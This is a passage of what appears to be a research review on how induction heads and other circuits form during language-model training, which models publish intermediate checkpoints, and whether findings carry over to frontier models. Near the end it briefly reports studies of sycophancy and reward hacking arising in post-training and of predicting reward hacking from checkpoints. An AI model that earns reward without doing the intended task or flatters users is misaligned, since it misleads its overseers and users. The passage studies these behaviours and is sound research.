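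The main test used 34 tasks in which a model sees five worked examples and has to produce an answer of its own, such as "Cairo" after examples that pair other countries with their capitals. In some tasks there are so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples anyway, and a model can do well by copying. One task, for instance, asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four answers. The researchers therefore tested each model a second time with the correct answer kept out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

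| Kind of task | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing or counting letters | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering from a passage | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

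The overall result of 22.1 against 15.1 per cent makes the HAPAX model look better than it is. In a task such as labelling a review positive or negative, excluding the correct answer means all five examples have the wrong label. A model that follows its examples will then be wrong nearly every time, and the ordinary model's accuracy on that task fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent. The comparison therefore measures resistance to misleading examples as much as the ability to learn from examples.

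The HAPAX model did better on both word forms and translation, where the comparison is fairer because excluding the answer made almost no difference. The two models were also close overall with the original examples, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exclusion. Models can learn to do such tasks from examples with much less copying and without the usual phase change.

The timing also suggests that the phase change was not a necessary first step. In two further pairs of runs, the ordinary models' in-context learning score peaked at step 1,600. With the answer excluded, accuracy on the 34 tasks stayed below 3 per cent until about step 3,000, then rose at the same time in the ordinary and HAPAX models. If the phase change had been necessary, accuracy should have risen later or not at all in the HAPAX models, which never went through it.

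The main comparison used a single seed. The two further pairs used different seeds and showed the same pattern, but they are not exact repetitions because they also used different hardware and a different number format. A pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern too. The HAPAX model scored 25.2 per cent and the ordinary model 23.0 per cent, or 30.3 and 18.4 per cent with the answer excluded.

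### What the HAPAX models still contained

The induction heads that survived HAPAX might still have contributed to the 34 tasks. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with only one in the HAPAX model, whose score rose gradually. Some matching may have survived partly because previous-token heads have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word. When the researchers inserted the output of an early layer containing such heads into an untrained network, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some heads may therefore tend towards prefix matching even before training.

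A stricter version of the mask also treated similar tokens as repeats, such as "National" with and without a space in front. It covered 52.5 per cent of tokens and reduced copying by 89 per cent. The model trained with this mask scored 10.9 per cent on the 34 tasks, about half the ordinary model's accuracy. The tasks may need more induction than the results with the milder mask suggested, or the model may have scored lower because it lost over half of its training signal. The random-mask control can't distinguish between these explanations because it was matched to the milder mask.

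The mask also made training penalize copying, beyond removing the reward for it. At every position that still counted toward the loss, the pair of tokens was new, so any token an induction head would have copied was wrong. This probably explains why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. These heads could still find the earlier occurrence of the current token, but their output made a repetition less likely.

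The two models may also have solved the tasks in different ways. Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model lost accuracy more gradually as the researchers removed more of these heads. They infer that the HAPAX model's strategies were more spread out. If so, HAPAX shows that a model can learn these tasks in a less concentrated way, but not that ordinary models do.

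Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model, and its few-shot accuracy depended on them. A model evidently does not need many strong induction heads before it can form function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism could still be right if a weak early form of matching is enough.

HAPAX also clarifies what the in-context learning score measures. In the ordinary model, the score rose suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had found. In the HAPAX model, it stayed near zero and then became negative, even as few-shot accuracy improved. When the researchers calculated the score only from tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump and the two models were hard to tell apart. The sudden rise therefore mostly reflects copying. This strengthens the link between induction heads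 and the score, but makes the phase change much weaker evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

### Penalties that miss their target

The researchers had first tried to suppress induction heads more directly, by adding a penalty for prefix-matching attention, much as Chen and colleagues had penalized syntactic attention. When they measured the attention on artificial sequences, the model learned to avoid the pattern there but kept using it in ordinary text. When they measured it on the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy because it had learned to read the information from a neighbouring position, where the penalty did not apply.

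They also tried resetting a head to random weights whenever its score rose above 0.3. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way formed three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimizer state for those heads, training got stuck.

If researchers suppress an attention pattern and the ability survives, the network may have moved the same computation somewhere that their measure does not cover. In that case, they would be wrong to conclude that the ability does not depend on that computation. Researchers therefore need to check that the function has gone as well as the pattern they use to detect it. The random-repetition test did this for copying. In the BERT experiment, some of the grammatical ability that survived suppression could have come from syntactic information that reached the prediction by another path.

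### Adding copying

An intervention can also strengthen a structure. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with 130 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string again. Before each piece of natural text, the training program inserted an exercise with probability

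$$m(t) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the number of natural tokens so far and $T$ is the total planned. The exercises were therefore common at first and disappeared by the end. Other models had exercises in which the second string was reversed, or a mixture of both kinds. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps on sequences of the same length, so the comparison was between copying exercises and the natural text they displaced.

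The exercises increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard tests, the best model trained with exercises always scored within 0.3 percentage points of the model trained only on natural text. On separate simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

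Sabry and Belz then removed the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores. This did more harm than removing random heads, and it harmed the models trained only on natural text most, in relative terms. The models trained with the exercises had more induction activity but depended less on their strongest heads, apparently because the activity was spread over more of them. Sabry and Belz conclude that eliciting a mechanism does not necessarily make a model depend on it.

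This result is a reason for caution about prefix-matching scores, since a higher score need not mean that the ability depends more on the head. It is weaker evidence that induction heads contribute nothing to few-shot learning. Average scores on the standard tests were only 22 to 24 per cent, so a difference between small models would be hard to detect. The exercises also took the place of natural text in training, and the harm from seeing less of it could have cancelled out a benefit from better copying. If natural text already produces enough induction heads, adding more would not help, even if few-shot learning requires some.

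The last possibility resembles what Chen and colleagues found in BERT, where promoting syntactic attention did not improve the model's grammar but suppressing it made the grammar worse. An experiment that only strengthens a structure can easily fail to show that the structure matters.

### Needed for learning or used afterwards

Blocking a structure during training and removing it from the finished network can give different answers, and all four combinations make sense:

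| Blocking it during training | Removing it afterwards | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the ability | Harms the ability | The network needs the structure to learn and goes on using it |
| Harms the ability | Does no harm | The structure is a temporary support |
| Does no harm | Harms the ability | The network uses the structure but could have learned another way |
| Does no harm | Does no harm | The structure is a by-product or has a substitute |

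Syntactic attention seems to belong in the top row, since pruning the heads that track syntax also hurts trained models more than pruning other heads. The image networks may need their single-class neurons only temporarily. Chen and colleagues cite later research which found that a network needs such neurons only briefly, early in training.

The third row is the easiest to misread. If blocking a structure does no harm, researchers may conclude that ordinary networks do not use it, when in fact the altered network has learned a substitute. HAPAX may be an example, because the two models responded so differently to losing previous-token heads. To find out, researchers would need to remove the same kinds of heads from both models and compare the damage task by task. Anyone who wants to predict how an ordinary model will behave needs to know which mechanism it uses, even if another would have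 worked.

Because heads can be redundant, removal tests need to cover groups of heads, and training-time tests need to block every head that could take over the same function.

The strongest case would combine interventions with different side effects. Smeared keys changed the architecture, HAPAX changed which tokens counted toward the loss, and Sabry and Belz changed the training text. If induction heads and an ability changed together under all three, a single side effect would be unlikely to explain it. The evidence for the in-context learning score comes close to this, since the score rose early with smeared keys and failed to rise under HAPAX. Few-shot learning has not followed induction heads in the same way. It survived when HAPAX weakened them and did not reliably improve when Sabry and Belz strengthened them.

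These experiments take a lot of compute because every condition and seed needs its own training run. In the main HAPAX comparison, each one-billion-parameter model took 576 GPU-hours and each 2.8-billion-parameter model took 1,344. Training three seeds of both conditions at the larger size would take about 8,000 GPU-hours. Researchers can save much of this compute by starting from a checkpoint shortly before the structure forms, as Chen, Luo and Pan did with Pythia, but only if the developer has published such a checkpoint.

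## Which models have published intermediate checkpoints

Few developers publish the intermediate checkpoints that developmental evidence requires, and most of those that do are nonprofits or universities. Many more publish only a model's final weights.

### Open weights and open training histories

Researchers can use the final weights of an open-weight model to measure its attention heads, remove them and see which abilities suffer. To see how those heads formed, they need an open training history, which adds earlier checkpoints and records of how the model was trained. How much of that history they need depends on the experiment. Plotting a head's prefix-matching score over training requires only the earlier weights. Testing whether particular text contributed to a change also requires the training data. Repeating part of a run with one thing changed requires the data in its original order,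 the training code and ideally the optimizer's state.

A model's training history can be only partly open. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on open search agents, gives the example of DR Tulu. Its developers released the pipeline that trained it as an agent, but they started from an open-weight model whose pretraining data and recipe are not fully available. Outsiders can study what the agent training changed, but not how the structures already in the model formed.

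The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come close to closed ones on some tests. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code generation, collects developers' own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 90.6 per cent, Moonshot's Kimi K3 88.3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 88.2, compared with 88.8 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral had announced the weights of Mistral Large 4 but not yet released them.

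Most releases described as open seem to include only the weights. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* calls open weights only partial transparency and names Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, among the best open-weight models. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, likewise says that most such releases stop at weights, though it was promoting a more open release of its own. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also published technical reports on several models. A report can describe how training went, but outsiders can't use it to measure a structure that the developer did not think to track.

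### The main releases

Pythia set the precedent in 2023 with 154 published checkpoints of each model. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released its first OLMo models in February 2024 and has published two full generations since. Ai2's *OLMo 2* page lists models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, about twenty times Pythia's token count. When Ai2 released *Olmo 3* in November 2025, it began to speak of opening the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset that went into the model.

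K2-Horizon, a family of six models from MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), has the largest checkpoint history in the table below. Its flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 23 billion. The family's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), lists 380 public checkpoints, including 68 for the flagship.

In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of small models in five sizes, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. *Introducing Olmicro* presents the suite as a successor to Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge.

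| Release | Largest model (parameters) | Its training tokens | Public checkpoints | Checkpoints from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2023 | 12 billion | 0.3 trillion | 154 per model, mostly every 1,000 steps | None, as the models had no post-training |
| OLMo 2, 2024 | 32 billion | Up to 6 trillion | Throughout pretraining, some 1,000 steps apart | Yes |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | 32 billion | About 6 trillion | From all three stages before post-training, some 1,000 steps apart | Yes, with gaps |
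| K2-Horizon, 2026 | 375 billion | 17 trillion | 380 in all, 68 for the largest model | Yes |
| Olmicro, 2026 | 2.7 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1,707 in all, mostly every 1,000 steps | None, as the suite consists of base models |

Published checkpoints are less complete for post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used every released checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, six intermediate ones and the final model. Ai2 provides only the last few checkpoints of one Olmo 3 assistant because of a checkpointing problem, according to its *olmo 3.1 32b instruct* page.

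Checkpoint spacing varies more than it appears to in the table, because a step of K2-Horizon's flagship covers 34 million tokens, sixteen times as many as a step of Pythia. IFM usually kept a permanent checkpoint every 5,000 steps, or 168 billion tokens, so the first would come long after the phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed, which had ended by 5 billion tokens. The flagship has 68 public checkpoints, fewer than the 90 that this spacing would produce in pretraining alone. Unless IFM published extra checkpoints from the start of the run, the public ones are of little use for dating induction heads.

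Smaller suites may therefore be better for studying early structures. Olmicro is also small enough for other groups to retrain. Ai2 pretrained the smallest model in about a day on eight GPUs, so ten more seeds would take roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. However, four fifths of Olmicro's layers are recurrent rather than attention layers, so its induction circuits may form differently from Pythia's.

Few large models have been released with frequent checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which abilities appear, needed such models. It used Pythia, OLMo 2, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and two 7-billion-parameter models from LLM360, the open-source project that also includes K2-Horizon. The largest of these models had 13 billion parameters.

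Other developers publish a few checkpoints from major points in training instead of a regular series. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model with checkpoints from every major stage of training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) offers "major" intermediate checkpoints, separate ones for each post-training stage, and all of its training data. The model in *Reversible Foundations* (2026) grew in stages from 2 billion to 120 billion parameters, and its developers published one checkpoint from the end of each stage. With checkpoints like these, researchers can tell which stage introduced a structure, but rarely what else changed at the same time.

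### Data order and optimizer state

All five releases in the table include their training data, but repeating a run also requires the data order. Pythia's developers published the exact order. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, with one order for the 3.7- and 36-billion-parameter models and another for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Within each pair, the batches were identical at every step, so researchers can compare sizes on the same text, as they can with Pythia. No model trained on both orders, so a difference between the pairs could come from the order or from the models themselves.

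When a model has no published intermediate checkpoints but its training recipe is public, outsiders can rerun parts of the training and save their own. The group cbai-eval-awareness wanted to know when Olmo 3's outputs start to mention the possibility of being tested. According to its page *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, the group repeated the first 100 steps of the model's fine-tuning with Ai2's data in the original order, saving a checkpoint every 25 steps. Outsiders could not have done this if the fine-tuning data had been private, even with open weights.

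Releases less often include the optimizer's state. *K2-Horizon*'s list of released artifacts does not include it. Ai2 says researchers can resume training from Olmicro's checkpoints. They can do this more exactly if they have the optimizer's state.

IFM pretrained its flagship model in two phases and started the second from the weights alone. To restart training, it raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps, and it also changed the mix of training text. Someone who restarted a public checkpoint in the same way to study an abrupt change would add a second warmup to the run, which would be a new confound.

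### What even an open history leaves out

A run's published checkpoints follow the path that led to the final model, but large runs also have paths that their developers abandoned. When the loss jumped on its flagship model, IFM usually restarted from the latest checkpoint, but 40 times it went further back, once by 4,217 steps. Near step 200,500 of the first phase, it resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before restarting from an earlier one got training past the problem.

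These restarts removed many loss spikes from the final path. In the first phase, IFM counted 83 spikes on the path it kept and 184 on the paths it discarded. A researcher with only the checkpoints would see far fewer spikes than occurred. If a structure tended to form during spikes, the checkpoints could also understate the link between the spikes and its formation.

A series of checkpoints can also include merged weights. IFM started the flagship's next stage, mid-training, from the average of four late checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart, so no single training step produced the starting weights. Later it trained five specialized versions of the model separately and merged them. A structure that appears just after a merge may come from the merge itself, so a plot of all 68 checkpoints on one axis should mark the merges.

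K2-Horizon is easier to interpret than Pythia in one respect. During pretraining, all of its models except the smallest kept a constant learning rate after warmup, so learning rate decay doesn't complicate comparisons between their middle and final pretraining checkpoints.

Training logs can sometimes answer questions about timing that checkpoints can't, because they record every step. IFM used its logs to test whether the size of the gradient could predict a spike. It was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when an increase of one standard deviation nearly doubled the odds of one starting. Because the rise came so late, IFM thought it might be part of the spike and did not count it as an early warning. Checkpoints 250 steps apart could not have shown this. But logs contain only what the developer chose to record, and researchers can't search them later for an attention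 head.

### What storage costs

The space that a set of checkpoints takes up is

$$S = n\,b\,N$$

where $n$ is the number of checkpoints, $N$ the number of parameters and $b$ the number of bytes stored for each parameter. Published weights usually take two bytes each. To resume training exactly, developers often store a more precise copy of each weight and Adam's two running averages, at four bytes apiece, which makes twelve. With as many checkpoints as Pythia has, the totals are:

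| Parameters | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.2 TB | 13 TB |
| 70 billion | 22 TB | 129 TB |
| 1 trillion | 308 TB | 1,848 TB |

The final weights of K2-Horizon's flagship take up 758 gigabytes. If its other checkpoints are the same size, all 68 take up about 52 terabytes, more than twice the size of the family's published training data.

To compare this with the cost of training, suppose that storage costs \$20 per terabyte per month. Keeping the 52 terabytes for a year then costs about \$12,000. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six operations per active parameter per token:

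$$6 \times (23.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{24}$$

A GPU that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second would need about 1.5 million hours for this. At \$2 an hour, pretraining would cost about \$3 million, and a year's storage would add less than half a per cent to that. The prices and the GPU's speed are assumptions, but they could be wrong by a factor of ten without making storage a major expense.

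IFM saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or about 1,800 over the flagship's pretraining. Keeping them all with optimizer state would take about 8,200 terabytes and cost around \$2 million a year at the same price. IFM says it deletes older checkpoints to limit storage.

Cost can therefore explain why developers keep only a fraction of their checkpoints, but it is a poor explanation for not publishing the ones they keep, especially for small models. For example, 154 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

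The resources required may be a bigger obstacle for the people who would use the checkpoints than for the developers who would release them. Downloading 308 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection takes about four weeks. IFM recommends eight high-end GPUs to run one checkpoint of its flagship model, and a study of training has to run many. Developers may reasonably doubt that many outsiders could use the checkpoints from a trillion-parameter model.

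Preparing checkpoints for release also takes work. In September 2026, IFM offered only the finished version of its flagship model and promised in the model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, that the intermediate checkpoints would follow. They were public by November.

### Other reasons to withhold checkpoints

Judging by incentives alone, competition, misuse and legal exposure are plausible motives as well.

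Competition is probably a company's strongest reason not to publish intermediate checkpoints. A series of checkpoints shows when each ability improved, and a rival who also knew what the developer changed at each point could work out which changes had helped. The final weights reveal much less about which changes helped. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that research or commercial interests determine which models are available, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. It suggests that closing this gap will probably require institutions in several sectors to coordinate.

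Some models' weights are unreleased even though their training methods are public. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides recipes and results for all of its training runs, but weights for only 16 transformer models. The 48 runs of another architecture have no public weights because only the transformers "were cleared for release". The paper doesn't explain why the others weren't cleared. Anyone who wants those models has to retrain them from the public recipes.

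Whether the risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a checkpoint depends on the stage of training. A developer has some reason to withhold a checkpoint from early in post-training, because it may be capable but not yet have learned to refuse dangerous requests. This concern applies less to pretraining checkpoints if the developer already publishes the final pretrained model, since the earlier ones are mostly weaker versions of it. The Apertus developers release their post-training checkpoints, but only to people who accept an acceptable use policy.

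Legal exposure comes mainly from the training data, but checkpoints could add to it. In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite research finding that models gradually forget text from early in training unless they see it again. An early checkpoint might therefore reproduce a copyrighted passage that the finished model no longer can. They also cite a study in which attempts to identify the texts in Pythia's training data did barely better than guessing. The added risk may therefore be small for text that appears only once or twice. If a developer has already published its training data, checkpoints reveal little more about what the data contains, which may be one reason open data and open checkpoints tend to come together.

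### Who can study unpublished checkpoints

Closed laboratories don't even publish the final weights of their flagship models, so only their staff and any outsiders they admit can study how those models developed. Public accounts of what the staff do with the checkpoints can be hard to find. Biderman and colleagues write that laboratories predict how the loss should fall and treat an early departure from the prediction as a sign of trouble, but they add in a footnote that they know this from personal communication and are not aware of any clear public writing about it.

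IFM has since described a similar practice. Every half hour, a program read the flagship model's recent losses. If they stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and at least one exceeded 1.2, the program returned the run to an earlier checkpoint. IFM also tested each model on ten measures of ability after every stage of mid-training. A developer can use these checks to detect a change, but they do not involve looking for the mechanism inside the network.

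Outside evaluators could look for developmental evidence if a laboratory gave them the intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but this will help only if the promise covers earlier checkpoints as well as finished models.

A laboratory could publish some results without releasing any weights. For example, its staff could run the prefix-matching test on every checkpoint they have kept and publish the scores, which would disclose little about the training data or the recipe. Other researchers would have to trust the laboratory's measurements, or an evaluator who had checked them, and could not test a rival structure that nobody had measured. They would at least learn whether induction heads form in the largest models at about the same point in training as in Pythia.

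## Whether findings on open models carry over to frontier models

Outsiders cannot examine a closed frontier model's checkpoints, so they have to infer its history from models whose checkpoints are public. The inference has four steps:

1. In open models, a mechanism formed in a certain way during training and produced an ability.
2. The frontier model has the same ability, or a structure that looks like the mechanism.
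3. So the frontier model uses the same mechanism.
4. So its mechanism formed in the same way.

All the confounds that affect developmental evidence within one model also threaten the first step. The second step is often easy to check, but only for the ability, because outsiders can observe only a closed model's behaviour. Behaviour gives little support to the third step, since even the tiny XOR network contained 85 circuits that could each account for what it did.

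Researchers can look for the structure itself in an open-weight model, but two structures that work differently can pass the same test. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this kind, a head in an earlier layer finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position right after it. In the usual kind, the earlier-layer head records which token came before each position. Both kinds would score well on prefix matching, so a researcher who assumed that GPT-2's induction heads could form only after previous-token heads could be wrong about how they developed.

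The fourth step can fail even when the third is sound. Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX models without the usual phase change, so finding these heads in a finished model does not show that the model went through that change.

### What stayed the same across Pythia

The best evidence that findings carry over is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tracked how Pythia models performed four simple tasks over 300 billion tokens of training. The models had to choose between two names, as in the "Mary" and "John" example, pick a pronoun to fit a name, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. The researchers tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint,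 they estimated how much each connection mattered and kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

For the name task, they also worked out the algorithm in the finished 160-million-parameter model. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this to steer "name-mover" heads towards copying the other name to the output. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name. To check whether each step still mattered at other checkpoints and in larger models, the researchers compared the effect of disabling that step's heads with the effect of disabling everything that could feed into the same point. The first effect was generally more than 50 per cent of the second, and more than 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer.

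| | Over training | Across model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm for the name task | Stable once formed | Much the same from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Heads that carry it out | Changed, sometimes abruptly | Mostly the same types, but no duplicate-token heads in the 160-million-parameter circuit |
| Date of formation | – | Similar token counts, with name-mover heads appearing at 2 to 8 billion |
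| Number of components | Sometimes steady, sometimes not | Larger in larger models (correlations of 0.6 to 0.9) |

One head in the 160-million-parameter model became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model continued to solve the task. Claims about particular heads are therefore unlikely to carry over to frontier models.

Findings about when abilities appear may also not carry over to frontier models. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most common patterns first, which would make abilities appear at similar token counts whatever the model's size. If that is the reason, abilities could appear at different token counts in a frontier model trained on different text.

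The evidence that the algorithm is stable is also limited. The measurements began only once every type of head had appeared, so they leave out much of the early period in which Pythia models prefer the wrong name. The four tasks are also simple enough for a 160-million-parameter model to do. People most want to understand how frontier models do harder tasks, and Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that such tasks, which allow more solutions, would show different trends.

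In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give more general reasons for optimism about carry-over. They point to behaviours that recur across many kinds of network and to training settings that transfer from small models to large ones. But the theory they describe is mainly about aggregate statistics of learning, and two models could match on those statistics and still solve a task with different circuits.

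### The argument from continuity

Olsson and colleagues' sixth argument about induction heads explicitly extrapolates from small models to large ones. They had strong causal evidence only for small models, but every model with more than one layer, up to 13 billion parameters, formed induction heads and went through a phase change. In-context learning scores were also similar across these models, both before and after the phase change. Olsson and colleagues argue that if large models worked differently, their measurements should show some sign of where the difference begins, and they found none.

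This challenge is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether the measurements could have detected a change. The in-context learning score does not reflect how much better large models predict text, so it could easily miss a difference in mechanism.

Olsson and colleagues note that their models with more than 16 layers begin to have a few heads that find the earlier occurrence of a token but then lower the probability of repeating what followed. Some induction heads in the 40-layer model also do more than copy. One attends to the matching word when the model translates between English, French and German. When the model is given a list of labelled word pairs such as "purple snake: 2", another puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. This fits their view that induction heads explain more than literal copying, but a head that scores as an induction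 head may therefore have a wider role in a large model.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes the strongest alternative as follows: above some size, other mechanisms that combine layers may outweigh induction heads, because large models have more heads to form them. The paper grades the whole argument "Analogy", below the "Medium" it gives its correlational evidence, and that grade seems right.

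Later research on Pythia found two changes with model size that someone studying only the small models would have had no reason to expect. In models with over a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy depended little on pure induction heads. The link between accuracy and term frequency, which emerged late in training, appeared mainly in the larger models.

### More parameters, more data and different architectures

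Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, but K2-Horizon's flagship gives an idea of the gap between frontier models and those studied in circuit research. It has 134 times as many parameters as the largest model in which Tigges and colleagues traced circuits, or about 8 times as many counting only those active for each token. It was also trained on over 50 times as much text.

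*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* gives evidence that training on more text than Pythia matters. It compares Pythia with two other models that use about a billion parameters per token, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and tracks induction heads, which it identifies by their strong attention to the right token in a copying test. OLMo ended with three of these heads. One of them passed the attention threshold, narrowly, between 1.35 and 3.05 trillion tokens, far beyond where Pythia's training stopped. In all three models, only about a third of the heads that were in either the first or the final group of induction heads were in both.

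OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of the 64 "experts" in a layer. Many of the strongest open-weight models use this kind of architecture, but Pythia does not. Attention sinks formed more gradually in OLMoE than in OLMo. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from zero to 70 per cent between 52 and 264 billion tokens. In OLMoE, it rose from 3.5 to 42 per cent over a similar fivefold increase, from 20 to 104 billion tokens, and then kept climbing slowly. Both models ended between 75 and 81 per cent.

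The paper attributes the difference to architecture, on the grounds that both models trained on the same corpus. That is doubtful, and chance could also have contributed, since there was only one run of each model. The comparison cannot show whether experts change when induction heads form, because OLMoE already had induction heads at its first public checkpoint.

Differences in what attention heads become during training can easily be mistaken for effects of architecture. In both Pythia, a dense model, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, some early induction heads later lost their induction pattern. Removing these heads as a group at the end of training did not harm copying in Pythia but did in OLMoE. The Pythia heads had all become attention sinks, while OLMoE's two strongest had become heads that find earlier copies of the current token, which still helps with copying. One OLMoE head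 did become a sink, and removing it made almost no difference.

Attention may also work differently in frontier models. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with multi-head latent attention, in which the heads in each layer look up information from a shared, compressed vector. The study detected five induction heads among the model's 192 heads, all in one layer. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient to put them together. Five heads in one finished model are weak evidence for this explanation and don't show when the heads formed, but they are a reason not to assume that a circuit's layout will carry over.

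### Staged data, schedules and reinforcement learning

Pythia's developers kept the same mix of text throughout training, while many recent developers change it. Barez and colleagues describe two findings that suggest changing the mix can affect what forms in a network as well as when it forms. Bruijns and others (2026) found that a model trained on one task before another formed separable circuits for the two. Achille and others (2019) found that degrading a network's data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. These results make it risky to assume that a circuit that formed under a constant mix would form in the same way if the mix changed in stages, though neither shows what happens when a language model's developer adds more mathematics or code near the end of training.

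The evidence on training schedules is more direct. In Pythia-style models, the readout's learning rate affected when the readout reorganized. In Qu and Liu's small, unreplicated experiment, warmup determined whether induction heads formed at all. Batch size has the best-supported effect on timing, and frontier developers use much larger batches than those used to train Pythia.

Reinforcement learning leaves the largest gap, because most open training histories cover only pretraining, which comes before it. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks instead of giving it text to predict. Barez and colleagues write that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning reward without doing what the developer wanted) arise primarily during and because of post-training. A pretraining history might show the origins of the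 abilities these behaviours rely on, but it cannot show how the behaviours themselves developed.

Researchers with checkpoints from this stage can look for early signs of failure. Abahana and others (2026), cited by Barez and colleagues, compared successive checkpoints of models trained on human preferences and sorted the failures into types, such as reward hacking and a general collapse in quality. Measures such as the diversity of the model's outputs helped to predict later reward hacking. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the prediction rated the first as the higher risk about 82 per cent of the time. These measures are warning signs and do not identify a mechanism.

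### Substitutes for the missing history

When developers publish a model both before and after post-training, researchers can compare the two. Prakash and others (2024) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and several fine-tuned versions, on a task that required remembering which object was in which box. Largely the same circuit performed the task in every version, and fine-tuning had made it more effective. Such a comparison can show whether later training built a new mechanism or improved an old one, but not when the change happened. Results from brief fine-tuning also may not hold for long reinforcement learning.

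The comparison also needs a control. Barez and colleagues warn that the directions representing features keep drifting during training, so an old feature that has only changed direction may look like a new one when two models are compared. Comparing two pretraining checkpoints in the same way would show how much difference to expect from drift alone.

To find out when a change happened, researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model themselves and save checkpoints as they go. They could track a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. According to Barez and colleagues, Runjin Chen and others (2025) found that changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector. Steering the model along that vector during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait it acquired, which is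 better evidence of a causal link than the correlation. Researchers can use such experiments to learn how a given dataset produces a trait in an existing model. The direction probably existed before fine-tuning began, and how it arose in pretraining remains unknown.

Questions about pretraining require new training runs, which are practical only with small models. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text to find out how much repetition is needed for induction heads to form. They varied how often a token reappeared in the same context (frequency) and how often it was then followed by the same token as before (reliability). Induction heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not when the two values were swapped, although both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. In natural text, more repetition made the heads stronger but did not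 significantly change when they began to form.

A controlled study of this kind can answer which features of the data or the training settings affect a structure. Whether the answer holds for a frontier model is a separate question, and Aoyama and colleagues' formula for the timing of induction heads shows how uncertain the extrapolation is. Suppose a developer trains on 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, which is about as many tokens per step as K2-Horizon's flagship used. The formula then gives

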